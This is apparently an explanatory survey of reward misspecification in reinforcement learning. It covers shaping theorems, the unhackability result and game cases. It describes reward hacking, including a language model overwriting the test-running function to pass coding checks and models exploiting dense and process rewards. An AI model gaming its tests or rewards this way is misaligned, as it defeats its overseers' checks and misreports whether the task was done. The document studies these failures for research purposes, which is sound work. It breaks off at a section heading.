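# Reward misspecification in reinforcement learning: do sparse final-score rewards cause reward hacking, and do shaping, penalties and ensembles prevent it?

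## What a reward specifies, and the claim that a final score invites hacking

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Designers write the reward or train a separate model to produce it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system's behaviour to increase it. Engineers have trained game-playing programs and robots this way and, since 2022, have also used the method at scale on large language models. Sometimes the reward increases but the task remains undone, which researchers call reward hacking. People often blame this on rewards that arrive as a single score at the end, and often try to fix it by adding further rewards or penalties along the way. Judging either the explanation or the remedy requires a fairly exact account of what a reward specifies.

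### A robot with three rooms to clean

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a household robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A slightly extended version illustrates most of the terms needed here. The *state* of the house at any moment is the list of rooms that are already clean. The robot takes an *action*, which is either to clean one of the rooms or to wait. Its *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, usually a neural network in modern systems. After each action the robot receives a *reward*, say 1 if it has just cleaned a room and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, here a day's work.

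The *return* is the total reward over the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that cleans a room at each of the first three steps earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If it starts one step later, it earns 2.44. The learning algorithm searches for a policy with a high expected return and uses no other information about what the designers intended.

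The designers could reward the same work in other ways. A *sparse reward* is zero at almost every step and typically comes once, at the end, such as 3 points in the evening if the whole house is clean. A *dense reward* comes at many steps, like the point per room. Rewards also differ in what they score. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result, while a *process reward* scores the intermediate steps, for instance whether the robot swept before it mopped. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) drew this contrast for language models, where the steps are lines of written reasoning.

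How often a reward is given is separate from whether it scores results or methods, though writers often treat "sparse" and "outcome" as one idea, and "dense" and "process" as another. A point for each clean room is a dense outcome reward. An inspector who watches a recording of the whole day and then gives one mark for technique is giving a sparse process reward.

### When the number and the task part ways

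A *proxy reward* is the reward that designers use in training. It stands in for the *true reward*, which measures what they want. Experimenters can write down the true reward, but it is usually unavailable in practice. *Reward misspecification* is a gap between the proxy reward and the true reward.

Suppose each room is truly worth 1 but the designers pay only for the attic. By the proxy, cleaning the attic alone (1 point) beats cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (0 points). By the true reward the order flips, 1 against 2. Skalse and colleagues call two rewards *hackable* when some pair of policies π and π′ exists for which

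J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the expected return. Some gaps are harmless by this test. If the designers pay for the attic and the bedroom and forget the kitchen, the proxy omits a third of the job, and still the two rewards never rank two cleaning plans in opposite orders. So misspecification makes hacking possible without making it certain.

*Reward hacking* is behaviour that raises the proxy reward while failing or harming the intended goal. Two other failures can look like reward hacking to an outside observer.

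One is failure to learn. If random attempts almost never earn the reward, the algorithm has nothing to reinforce, and the proxy and true rewards both stay low. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described such a case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said an early OpenAI project tried to train agents to operate web pages by keyboard and mouse, but the reward was too sparse for them to learn.

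The other is *goal misgeneralisation*, which *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines as a system competently pursuing a wrong goal even though the specification was correct. The standard example, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts, is a video game agent that receives reward if and only if it collects a coin. During training the coin is always at the end of the level. When the experimenters move it, the agent ignores the coin and runs to the end. The reward was correct and would have been zero for that run. But no training level distinguished "get the coin" from "go to the end", so the natural fix is to vary the levels rather than the reward. Both faults can occur in one system, which makes real incidents harder to classify than this example.

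### How a language model learns from scored answers

Much of the recent argument concerns language models, where the same vocabulary applies. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text written so far, an action as the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy as the model itself. A whole answer is one episode. The reward is typically zero for every token until the answer is complete, when the model receives a single number based on whether the answer matched the expected one or the program passed its tests. Developers commonly set γ to 1, so the final reward is not discounted for long answers.

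A widely used training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets a reward. The algorithm then computes how far each answer stands above or below its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that with an outcome reward, every token in an answer receives the same advantage. With a process reward, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from the steps that follow it. The standard version also includes a *KL penalty*, which discourages the model from moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference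 policy.

A concrete set-up shows what this does to a cheat. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, train a small model on programming problems, with 16 prompts per step and 16 answers to each. An answer earns 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing the tests. The environment has a loophole: an answer can redefine the function that runs the tests. *SimHack* (2026), which studies a similar environment, writes the reward as

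r = 0.5 · [compiles] + 3 · [solves the problem, or passes the weaker check].

In an invented group of 16 answers, 14 compile but fail, one solves the problem, and one overwrites the tests. Each failure gets a reward of 0.5 and the other two answers get 3.5 each, so the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.99. The correct solution and the cheat each get an advantage of +2.65, and each failure gets −0.38.

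How strongly training reinforces a cheat also depends on how many honest solutions are in the group. A single cheat would get an advantage of +3.87 if the group had no honest solutions, but only +0.88 if it had eight. Training therefore reinforces the same loophole most strongly on problems that the model can rarely solve.

### The case against the final score

The final-score explanation is most convincing in this setting. A reward that depends only on the result gives a cheat the same score as honest work when both produce that result. The algorithm then reinforces every step of the cheat, including planting the fake test function. Where honest success is rare, most of the successes it reinforces may be cheats.

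*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) makes this case for models that answer science questions by guessing a result and then checking it. When the reward is for matching the final answer, guessing and checking always scores better than giving up, and a correct answer gets the same reward whether the model derived it or found it by search. The paper presents this as a conjecture and leaves the controlled training experiment to others. Wong and colleagues report the general belief, which follows from this conjecture, that rewarding the process gives a model fewer opportunities to hack.

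In the same interview with Patel, Karpathy complains about how training assigns credit. A model makes a hundred attempts at a math problem, three reach the right answer, and training makes every token in those three more likely, including the wrong turns. He calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". The description is fair, but it seems to explain slow learning better than hacking. Useless detours appear in both failed and successful attempts, so over enough samples the increases and decreases in their probability should roughly cancel. This doesn't happen with a cheat, because the cheat itself produces the reward.

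Uesato and colleagues argue that judging each action by itself can keep training from favouring systems that interfere with their own feedback. Suppose an assistant is trained on users' total satisfaction over many conversations. A policy that nudges users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy would score well, so training would favour it. If people instead judge each action by itself, the nudge may still happen, but its later effects on the user add nothing to its reward, so training doesn't select for it. This works even when nobody can detect the manipulation, whereas a penalty on manipulation requires someone to detect it. However, someone must understand the task well enough to judge individual actions. In chip layout, their example, measuring the finished product is far easier.

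### The rival account

On the other view, hacking comes from the gap between what designers measure and what they want, and it can appear regardless of when the reward is given. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, attribute such behaviour to misspecification of the task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. In one case, a robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. They write that a better specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. All of these are conditions on the block's final position, so designers could block this particular trick without scoring the arm's movements.

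Intermediate rewards can also be exploited. The boat that circled a lagoon hitting targets instead of finishing its race was collecting intermediate rewards. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that policies trained on dense rewards frequently repeat early reasoning steps known to earn partial credit, and its reward function deducts 0.3 for looping. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques and given a process reward when they resembled human ones. Late in training, the model produced the same critique over and over, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. Karpathy told Patel about a run in which a language model graded solutions and gave full marks to answers that trailed off into "dhdhdhdh".

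Yang and colleagues go further and argue that sparse rewards are *harder* to hack, since each added component gives the policy something else to exploit. They offer this as a point of discussion and do not report an experiment to support it. The other reports are working notes from particular training runs. They show that models hack some dense and process rewards, but not how often this happens compared with final scores.

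The two accounts also overlap, because the final-score explanation can be read as describing one common kind of measurement gap. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) treats the true reward for a reasoning task as one that also verifies that the process is complete and sound. A reward for the final answer alone is then misspecified, because it leaves out part of what the designers want. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) identifies false positives, meaning solutions that pass the check without being right, as the main weakness of checking final answers, which is a measurement problem. Even Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback wherever a reliable and complete metric exists. It is still disputed whether giving rewards earlier, or for more things, reduces hacking by itself or only when the new rewards capture something the old one missed.

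### Three properties to keep apart

Rewards differ in when the agent receives them, how many terms they have, and how accurately they measure what the designers want. Accuracy includes whether the reward accounts for how the agent reaches the result. The cleaning robot example shows that these three properties can vary independently.

| Reward for the robot | When it arrives | Terms | What it misses |
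|---|---|---|---|
| An inspector searches every room, under the rugs too | Evening | 1 | Little |
| A camera checks the visible floor | Evening | 1 | Dust under the rugs |
| The camera pays for each room as its floor clears | During the day | 1 | Dust under the rugs |
| A sensor pays for each gram of dust collected | During the day | 1 | Dust the robot tipped out itself |
| The camera pays per room, minus a charge for breakages | During the day | 2 | Dust under the rugs |

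The rewards in the second and third rows arrive at different times but have the same loophole. The reward in the first row doesn't have that loophole, even though it arrives no earlier than the one in the second.

The usual remedies change the reward in different ways. *Reward shaping* adds rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. One form, potential-based shaping, does this without changing the best policy. An *auxiliary penalty* subtracts reward for a particular behaviour, such as writing overlong answers. A *reward model* is a network trained on human or machine judgements, often comparisons of two answers, to predict how good an output is. Developers use one when they can recognise good work but can't write a rule for it. A *reward-model ensemble* combines the scores of several reward models so that one model's errors count for less.

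To find out which property of a reward matters, an experimenter has to change one and hold the others fixed. A clean test of timing would keep the same checks and the same total reward, and change only when the reward is given. Isolating timing is difficult. Wong and colleagues, for example, compare a full reward for passing all the tests with a reward proportional to the tests passed, and call the second one dense. Both rewards require running a finished program, so the comparison varies how finely the result is graded more than when the reward comes. A test of accuracy would keep the single final reward and repair the check behind it. If hacking then stops, the late reward alone wasn't enough to cause it. A test of the number of terms would add a term of known quality and compare it with a flawed one.

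Any of these comparisons also requires measuring the true reward, because a sparse reward can look safe simply because the policy never learned anything, including how to exploit the reward. Ordinary training projects rarely separate the properties, since designers usually make a reward denser by adding new terms, each with its own errors.

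## What theory proves about shaping and imperfect rewards

Proofs can isolate the effect of a single property of a reward, which training projects rarely do. One group of theorems describes extra rewards that can be added at every step without changing the ranking of all policies. Another describes which differences between a proxy and the true reward allow the two to rank policies in opposite orders.

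### A bonus that reverses the order

In a hypothetical boat race, crossing the finish line earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The boat can reach the finish at step 20. An untrained boat almost never gets there by accident, so the designer adds a bonus of 1 each time the boat passes a gate. The course has a gate every 4 steps, with the fifth and last at the finish line. The boat can also turn round and pass the same gate again every 4 steps, indefinitely.

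With γ = 0.99, a reward at step t counts for 0.99ᵗ of its face value. The two policies are then worth:

finish: 10 × 0.99²⁰ + (0.99⁴ + 0.99⁸ + 0.99¹² + 0.99¹⁶ + 0.99²⁰) ≈ 8.18 + 4.44 = 12.62

loop: 0.99⁴ + 0.99⁸ + 0.99¹² + … = 0.99⁴ / (1 − 0.99⁴) ≈ 24.38

The bonus makes looping worth more than finishing. With the finish reward alone, finishing was worth 8.18 and looping nothing. The loop's total passes finishing's 12.62 only at the nineteenth gate, at step 76, so a designer who tested the reward on 60-step runs would see finishing score higher.

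Klassen (2016) quotes a real case of this kind in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

### Paying for progress and charging for retreat

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such faults to the form of the bonus and gave a form that avoids them. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is a rough guess at how promising the state is. Moving from s to the next state s′ then earns an extra

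F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the race, the potential could be minus the number of gates between the boat and the finish, so it is −5 at the start, −4 after the first gate and 0 at the finish. Passing the first gate then adds 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04 to the reward, and going back past it adds 0.99 × (−5) + 4 = −0.95. The original bonus did not penalize going back.

The proof that this is safe takes a few lines. Add up the extra rewards over an episode of N steps, discounting each one:

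[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᴺΦ(s_N) − γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_{N−1})]

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so the sum reduces to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. If it ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀). The starting state comes before any action, so this amount is the same for every policy.

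| Reward | Finishing | Looping forever |
|---|---|---|
| Finish only | 8.18 | 0 |
| Finish, plus 1 per gate | 12.62 | 24.38 |
| Finish, plus potential-based term | 13.18 | 5.00 |

Both policies gain exactly 5 from the potential-based term, and the gap between them stays at 8.18.

Individual steps around a loop can earn a large reward, and a loop can even have a positive total, contrary to a common misstatement that Bahrpeyma (2026) corrects in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. The theorem rules out gaining by looping compared with doing something else. In the race, a boat that sits still before the first gate collects 0.05 per step, or 0.197 over four steps with discounting. A four-step loop through the gate and back also earns 0.197.

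Potential-based shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, so it preserves the ranking of all policies, not just the best one. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses that the ranking stays the same however wrong the potential is. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975, well before reinforcement learning researchers took it up.

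If shaping doesn't change the ranking of policies, its benefit must come from its effect on learning. Bahrpeyma recounts a result from Wiewiora (2003) for algorithms that keep a table of estimated values for every state and action. Adding the potential-based term has the same effect on behaviour as leaving the reward alone and initialising the table with Φ instead of zeros, provided the algorithm chooses actions by comparing their values within a state. The potential is thus an initial estimate that the algorithm corrects with experience. The ideal estimate is the value of each state under the best policy, which designers try to approximate. In one of Klassen's grid worlds, an attempted move succeeds 80% of the time, so the potential is minus the estimated number of steps to the goal, which is the distance divided by 0.8.

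Theory offers only partial results on how much a given potential helps. Bahrpeyma reports that Müller and Kudenko (2025) found, in experiments with neural networks, that adding a constant to the potential measurably changed how well shaping worked, although in theory the constant only shifts all returns equally.

### Why other bonuses carry no such guarantee

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If the designer knows nothing about how actions lead from one state to another or about the original reward, potential-based terms are the only additions guaranteed to preserve the best policies, apart from rescaling the original reward.

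A bonus that isn't potential-based can still be harmless. On this course, any gate bonus below about 0.41 is harmless for the original boat. At 0.40, finishing is worth 9.95 and looping 9.75. But if a boat reaches the first gate at step 4 and can turn tightly enough to pass it again every 2 steps, looping is worth 19.31 at the same bonus, while finishing is still worth 9.95. A designer who picks 0.40 is therefore relying on how tightly the boat can turn, often without knowing it. The potential-based term is safe for both boats.

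Researchers have proved more kinds of shaping reward safe by making further assumptions. Much of this work concerns curiosity bonuses, which pay an agent for reaching unfamiliar states and are not naturally differences of potentials. Bahrpeyma describes a method by Forbes and colleagues (2024) that subtracts the whole bonus again before the episode ends. In simple grid worlds with sparse rewards, uncorrected bonuses led agents to settle on worse policies. A later method from the same group corrects the bonus at each step using the learner's value estimates. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with very sparse rewards, this method kept the benefit of curiosity, while the earlier corrections did no better than exploring without shaping. Its guarantee assumes that the training algorithm runs only stable policies once it has converged.

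Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025) treat these bonuses as shaping based on what the agent knows as well as where it is. An agent with a badly designed bonus may stare at a television showing random static, because the static is always new. If the potential depends on the agent's knowledge, only rises and has an upper limit, the bonuses must eventually shrink towards zero. Under these conditions, for any chosen margin, there is also a point in training after which the policy's return on the original task stays within that margin of the best possible.

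### Where the episode ends, and potentials that change

The terminal condition is easy to overlook, but without it shaping can make an agent prefer a worse ending. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has reward 0 and potential 1,000, and the second has reward 100 and potential 10. An agent one step away from both, in a state of potential 0, receives a shaped reward of 1000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. The first is larger for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.99, the shaped rewards are 990 and about 110.

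The problem comes from the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N), which depends on where the episode stops and therefore on the agent's actions. Grześ had earlier proposed cancelling only the last shaping reward, but he shows that this fails because the same imbalance can occur one state earlier. The potential of the final state itself has to be zero, whichever state that is, even if the run stops only because a time limit expires. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in runs that pass through it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, and no step follows the last one to subtract its potential.

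Designers often want to improve the potential as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved that they may, if they keep the accounts straight. With Φ_k the potential in force at step k, the extra reward becomes

F_k(s, s′) = γΦ_{k+1}(s′) − Φ_k(s).

The shaping reward then subtracts the same version of the potential when the agent leaves a state as it added when the agent arrived, so the terms cancel as before and leave −Φ₀(s₀). *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on this result to refine its potential throughout training.

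Bahrpeyma is more cautious. Many algorithms store past steps and learn from them again later. If such an algorithm recomputes the arrival credit with a newer potential but keeps the old departure charge, the terms no longer cancel and the theorem does not apply. Recomputing both with the current potential is sound at that moment, but the reward then changes slightly each time the potential is revised. Bahrpeyma also argues that when the potential depends on the learner's own parameters, the guarantee holds for a larger problem that includes those parameters in its state, so quoting it as a guarantee about the original task would be a mistake.

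### The guarantee also protects a bad final reward

Now suppose a faulty finish sensor also gives a reward of 10 to a boat that cuts across the infield and reaches the line at step 8 without passing any gates. The shortcut is worth 10 × 0.99⁸ = 9.23, compared with 8.18 for the proper course. Potential-based shaping adds 5 to each, so the shortcut still scores higher, 14.23 to 13.18. The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves this ranking even though it is wrong.

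Breaking the terminal condition would help here. Suppose the boat's state records the gates it skipped, and the designer leaves the potential at −5 for a boat that crosses the line without passing any. The leftover term then lowers the shortcut's return by about 4.57 to 9.66, and the shortcut is no longer the best route. This works only because the leftover term is in effect a penalty on the final result, so the designer has corrected the final reward itself. In Grześ's example, the same kind of leftover term spoils a reward that was correct.

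An added term can correct a wrong ranking of policies only by changing it, and by the converse theorem, a term that can change the ranking has no general guarantee of safety. This applies to process rewards and penalties added to stop a cheat. Designers need to know that the new term measures something the final reward missed, which theorems about shaping cannot establish.

In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues proposed a way to convert any extra reward into potential-based form. Behboudian and colleagues later disputed that the conversion keeps the guarantee that shaping won't change which policy is best. If the guarantee does hold, an extra reward that could have changed the best policy loses that effect once converted.

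### When a proxy can rank policies the wrong way round

The second group of theorems concerns the imperfect reward. Skalse and colleagues call two rewards *unhackable* if they never rank two policies in opposite orders, so that raising the expected return on the proxy can never lower it on the true reward. A pair is automatically unhackable if one reward is *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy the same expected return, or if the two are *equivalent*, meaning that they rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues examine whether any other useful pairs are unhackable.

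The cleaning robot seemed to offer an example, since paying for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen never reversed two cleaning plans. But those plans were all definite choices of rooms. Let the robot also leave things to chance:

- Plan A cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else.
- Plan B cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen.

A scores higher than B under the proxy reward (0.6 to 0.5) but lower under the true reward (0.6 to 1.5). The mismatch between the two rewards was harmless only as long as the robot never randomised.

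Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, a pair of reward functions can be unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if the two are equivalent or at least one is trivial.

The argument is simplest if the robot can pick a policy at random each morning and follow it all day. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is trivial. Then some policy is best under both rewards, and another is worst under both. If the robot follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise, both expected returns rise steadily from minimum to maximum as λ goes from 0 to 1. Any other policy π therefore has the same proxy return as one of these mixtures and the same true return as one of them, possibly a different one. Say π matches the mixture with λ = 0.4 on the proxy and the mixture with λ = 0.6 on the true reward. The mixture with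 λ = 0.5 then beats π on the proxy and loses to it on the true reward, which contradicts the assumption that the rewards are unhackable. The same contradiction arises whenever the two values of λ differ, so they must be equal for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

For a policy that cannot remember a coin flip, the proof needs more machinery, based on how often the policy visits each situation. The return is a weighted sum,

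J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · n_π(s, a),

where n_π(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s. A policy is then a point in a space with one dimension for each state-action pair, and a reward is a direction in which returns rise. If two rewards point in truly different directions, some small move goes up along one and down along the other. The proof needs only that such moves are available, meaning that the set of policies includes every small enough change to the action probabilities of at least one policy in it.

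Considering only policies that already do well doesn't help, because the set of all policies within a given margin of the best still allows such moves. So does the set of policies that are nearly but not fully deterministic.

Language models sample their words, so they are stochastic policies, but it is less clear that the theorem applies to them directly. A particular network can represent only some of the possible policies, and these may not include every small change in probabilities. Skalse and colleagues give examples of infinite policy sets without this property, and a useful unhackable pair exists for one of them but not for another.

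### Finite sets of policies

With finitely many policies, however, there is always a non-trivial unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward. One way to find such a proxy is to alter the true reward gradually towards a reward that reverses some pair of policies, and to stop at the first tie. A pair must tie before it reverses, so at that point the altered reward treats as equal two policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it has not reversed any pair.

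*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a small gap in this theorem. If the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line, every comparison between them depends on one number, so making one pair tie makes all of them tie. The proof works if that case is excluded, which the paper describes as easily avoided in practice.

Proving that a safe proxy exists does not show how to write one. Skalse and colleagues analyze an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. Reward functions can produce 12 of the 24 conceivable orderings of these policies. In each of the 12, a designer can make exactly one pair of policies tie without making the reward trivial, and the pair depends on the ordering.

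Whether a natural simplification works may also depend on small differences in the numbers. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy reward is 1 for each. The proxy never ranks a less valuable set of rooms above a more valuable one. If the kitchen is really worth 3, the same proxy fails because it gives the attic and bedroom together 2 and the kitchen 1, while their true values are 2.5 and 3.

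### How much a hackable pair matters

Almost any imperfect reward is hackable in this sense, so the label is a weak warning. Skalse and colleagues say their own definition is arguably too strict. A reward can count as hackable because of a policy that does great good while earning little proxy reward, even if training would never find that policy. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to learn a policy that solves climate change. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that knowing a pair of rewards is hackable doesn't show whether the policy that training produces will be good, bad or catastrophic.

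*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a different definition, from Laidlaw and colleagues, in which hacking occurs when the best policy for the proxy does worse on the true reward than a given reference policy. This definition allows positive results, and the paper proves one for its repaired rewards.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the impossibility result to systems that plan inside a *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts what each action leads to. The paper proves that even with a correct reward, errors in the simulator produce the same kind of reversal whenever the policy set is rich enough. The proof compares the slopes of the simulated and real returns. At any policy, either some small change raises one return and lowers the other, or the slopes point the same way. If they point the same way everywhere, the two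 returns rank policies identically. Skalse and colleagues' theorem follows as a special case.

The same paper also bounds the size of these reversals. Let δ be the largest error in the simulator's predicted probabilities, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the simulator and reality rank two policies in opposite orders, at least one of the two margins is at most roughly 100δ when γ = 0.9, or 10,000δ when γ = 0.99, so the same small error allows much larger reversals when the agent looks further ahead.

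If a proxy reward differs from the true reward by at most e at every step, its estimate of each policy's return is off by at most e/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The proxy therefore cannot rank two policies in the wrong order when the gap in their true returns and the gap in their proxy returns are both larger than that amount. For e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 1. This bound helps only if the error is small everywhere. It gives no protection when a reward is accurate on typical behaviour but badly wrong in a few unusual situations, and an optimiser tends to end up in those situations.

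### Omitted features and stopping early

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) study proxies that leave out some of what the designers care about. According to Skalse and colleagues, they prove that optimising such a proxy can drive the true reward arbitrarily low. The result assumes that each further improvement in a feature is worth less than the last and requires giving up more of the other features.

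An invented example shows how these combine. Let a be the cleanliness of the attic and b that of the kitchen, with true value ln a + ln b, and let limited effort require a² + b² = 50. An even split gives a = b = 5 and a true value of 3.22. A proxy that counts only the attic is ln 5 = 1.61 at that point, and the robot can raise it by at most 0.35, to 1.96, by moving effort from the kitchen to the attic. At a = 7 and b = 1, the true value is 1.95. At a = 7.07, b is about 0.12 and the true value is −0.14, and it falls without limit as b approaches zero. In the earlier example, omitting the kitchen from the proxy did no harm as long as the robot never randomised, but there cleaning one room took nothing from another.

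This kind of damage grows with optimisation, which suggests stopping before it begins. Karwowski and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule from the geometry of visit counts. For example, suppose a robot has a nine-hour day. The proxy reward is 2 for each hour in the attic and 1 for each hour in the kitchen, while the true reward is 1 for the attic and 2 for the kitchen. Training starts with the robot idle and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest.

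| Hours in attic, kitchen | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6, 3 | 15 | 12 |
| 9, 0 | 18 | 9 |

At first the robot fills idle time, spending two hours in the attic for each hour in the kitchen, and both returns rise. Once the day is full, it can raise the proxy only by moving hours out of the kitchen, and each hour moved lowers the true return by 1.

If the two rewards are drawn as arrows, the angle between them is 37°. The true return is certain to rise as long as training moves in a direction within 90° − 37° = 53° of the proxy's arrow. Filling idle time moves exactly along that arrow. Swapping kitchen hours for attic hours moves at 72° to it, which is more than 53°, so the stopping rule ends training at six hours in one room and three in the other.

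Applying the rule requires knowing a limit on how far the true reward's direction can lie from the proxy's, but not the true reward itself. Most designers don't know even that limit. The rule can also stop well short of the best outcome. Nine hours in the kitchen would have had a true return of 18, but no one could have worked that out from the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues similarly conclude from their impossibility theorem that designers have to limit either the available policies or the amount of optimisation. KL penalties are one way to do this, while ensembles are meant to make the proxy harder to exploit. Skalse and colleagues also advise using a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then testing that policy before deployment.

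### Ranking and timing

These results about proxies hold whether the reward comes early or late. In the formula for J(π), a reward is a list of numbers, one for each state-action pair, and mostly zeros if the reward is sparse. Whether two lists can rank policies in opposite orders depends on the comparisons they produce between policies, so a list with a single non-zero entry can match the true ranking as well as a full one.

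Together, the two groups of theorems imply that making a proxy reward denser with potential-based shaping neither creates nor removes opportunities for hacking. Adding a potential-based term to a proxy that gives reward only at the end can make it give reward at nearly every step. But the term shifts every policy's proxy return by the same constant, so the pairs of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders stay the same.

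Something similar holds for methods that split a final score and spread the pieces over the episode, which Bahrpeyma classes as redistribution. Chan and colleagues (2024) do this with the score for a finished text, assigning a share to each token. With γ = 1, as is common for language models, the shares add up to the original score and the ranking of plans does not change. With γ below 1, a positive reward counts for more when it arrives earlier, so timing can change which of two close plans ranks higher, for example by favouring the one that collects its rewards sooner.

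The theorems about rankings don't account for how training proceeds. A real algorithm tries only some of the possible policies. A late reward can leave it with nothing to learn from, while an early one can steer it towards a particular solution, whether or not that solution exploits a flaw in the reward. Skalse and colleagues make no assumptions about the training process and leave how often a hackable reward leads to hacking as a question for experiments.

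## Recorded cases from games and simulators

Since the 1990s, researchers have recorded reward hacking in games and simulators with intermediate rewards, penalties, and rewards based only on the final result. The records often include what the designers tried next, and a fix that worked is usually the best clue to what was wrong with the reward.

### A race without a finish

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect performance in the race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

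The boat found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players. Its score was also higher than is possible by completing the course normally.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the reward for hitting targets in the boat game as a shaping reward, which changed the best policy because it wasn't potential-based. OpenAI describes it as the game's own score, not a reward added to help training. The boat did not have a sparse final reward in either account.

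The two accounts imply different fixes. If finishing earned its own reward, making the target rewards potential-based would have been enough. If the targets were the only source of reward, that change would give every policy the same return and leave training nothing to improve, so the designer would have to add a reward for finishing.

OpenAI proposed three other remedies but did not test them: imitating human players, asking people to rate the boat's behaviour, and inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games. It warned that the last could carry over bad assumptions. A system that learned from racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as a minor fault even in settings where it is dangerous.

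In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) gave a simulated cyclist the task of balancing and then riding to a goal. The cyclist also earned rewards along the way, and it circled its starting point.

A rough calculation shows when circling earns more than riding to the goal. Suppose the reward is 1 for each metre of approach, with no deduction for retreat, and the goal is far off. On a circle of radius 50 metres, the cyclist gets 100 metres closer on one half of the lap and 100 metres farther away on the other, so it earns 100 for every 314 metres of riding. Riding straight at the goal earns about three times as much per metre, but only until the cyclist arrives. If the goal is a kilometre away and later rewards count in full, circling has earned more in total after about 3.1 kilometres. If later rewards are discounted strongly enough,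 circling never earns more, and is then only a behaviour that training settled on before finding a better one. Deducting reward for retreat removes the gain from circling in both cases.

### The brick and the robot arm

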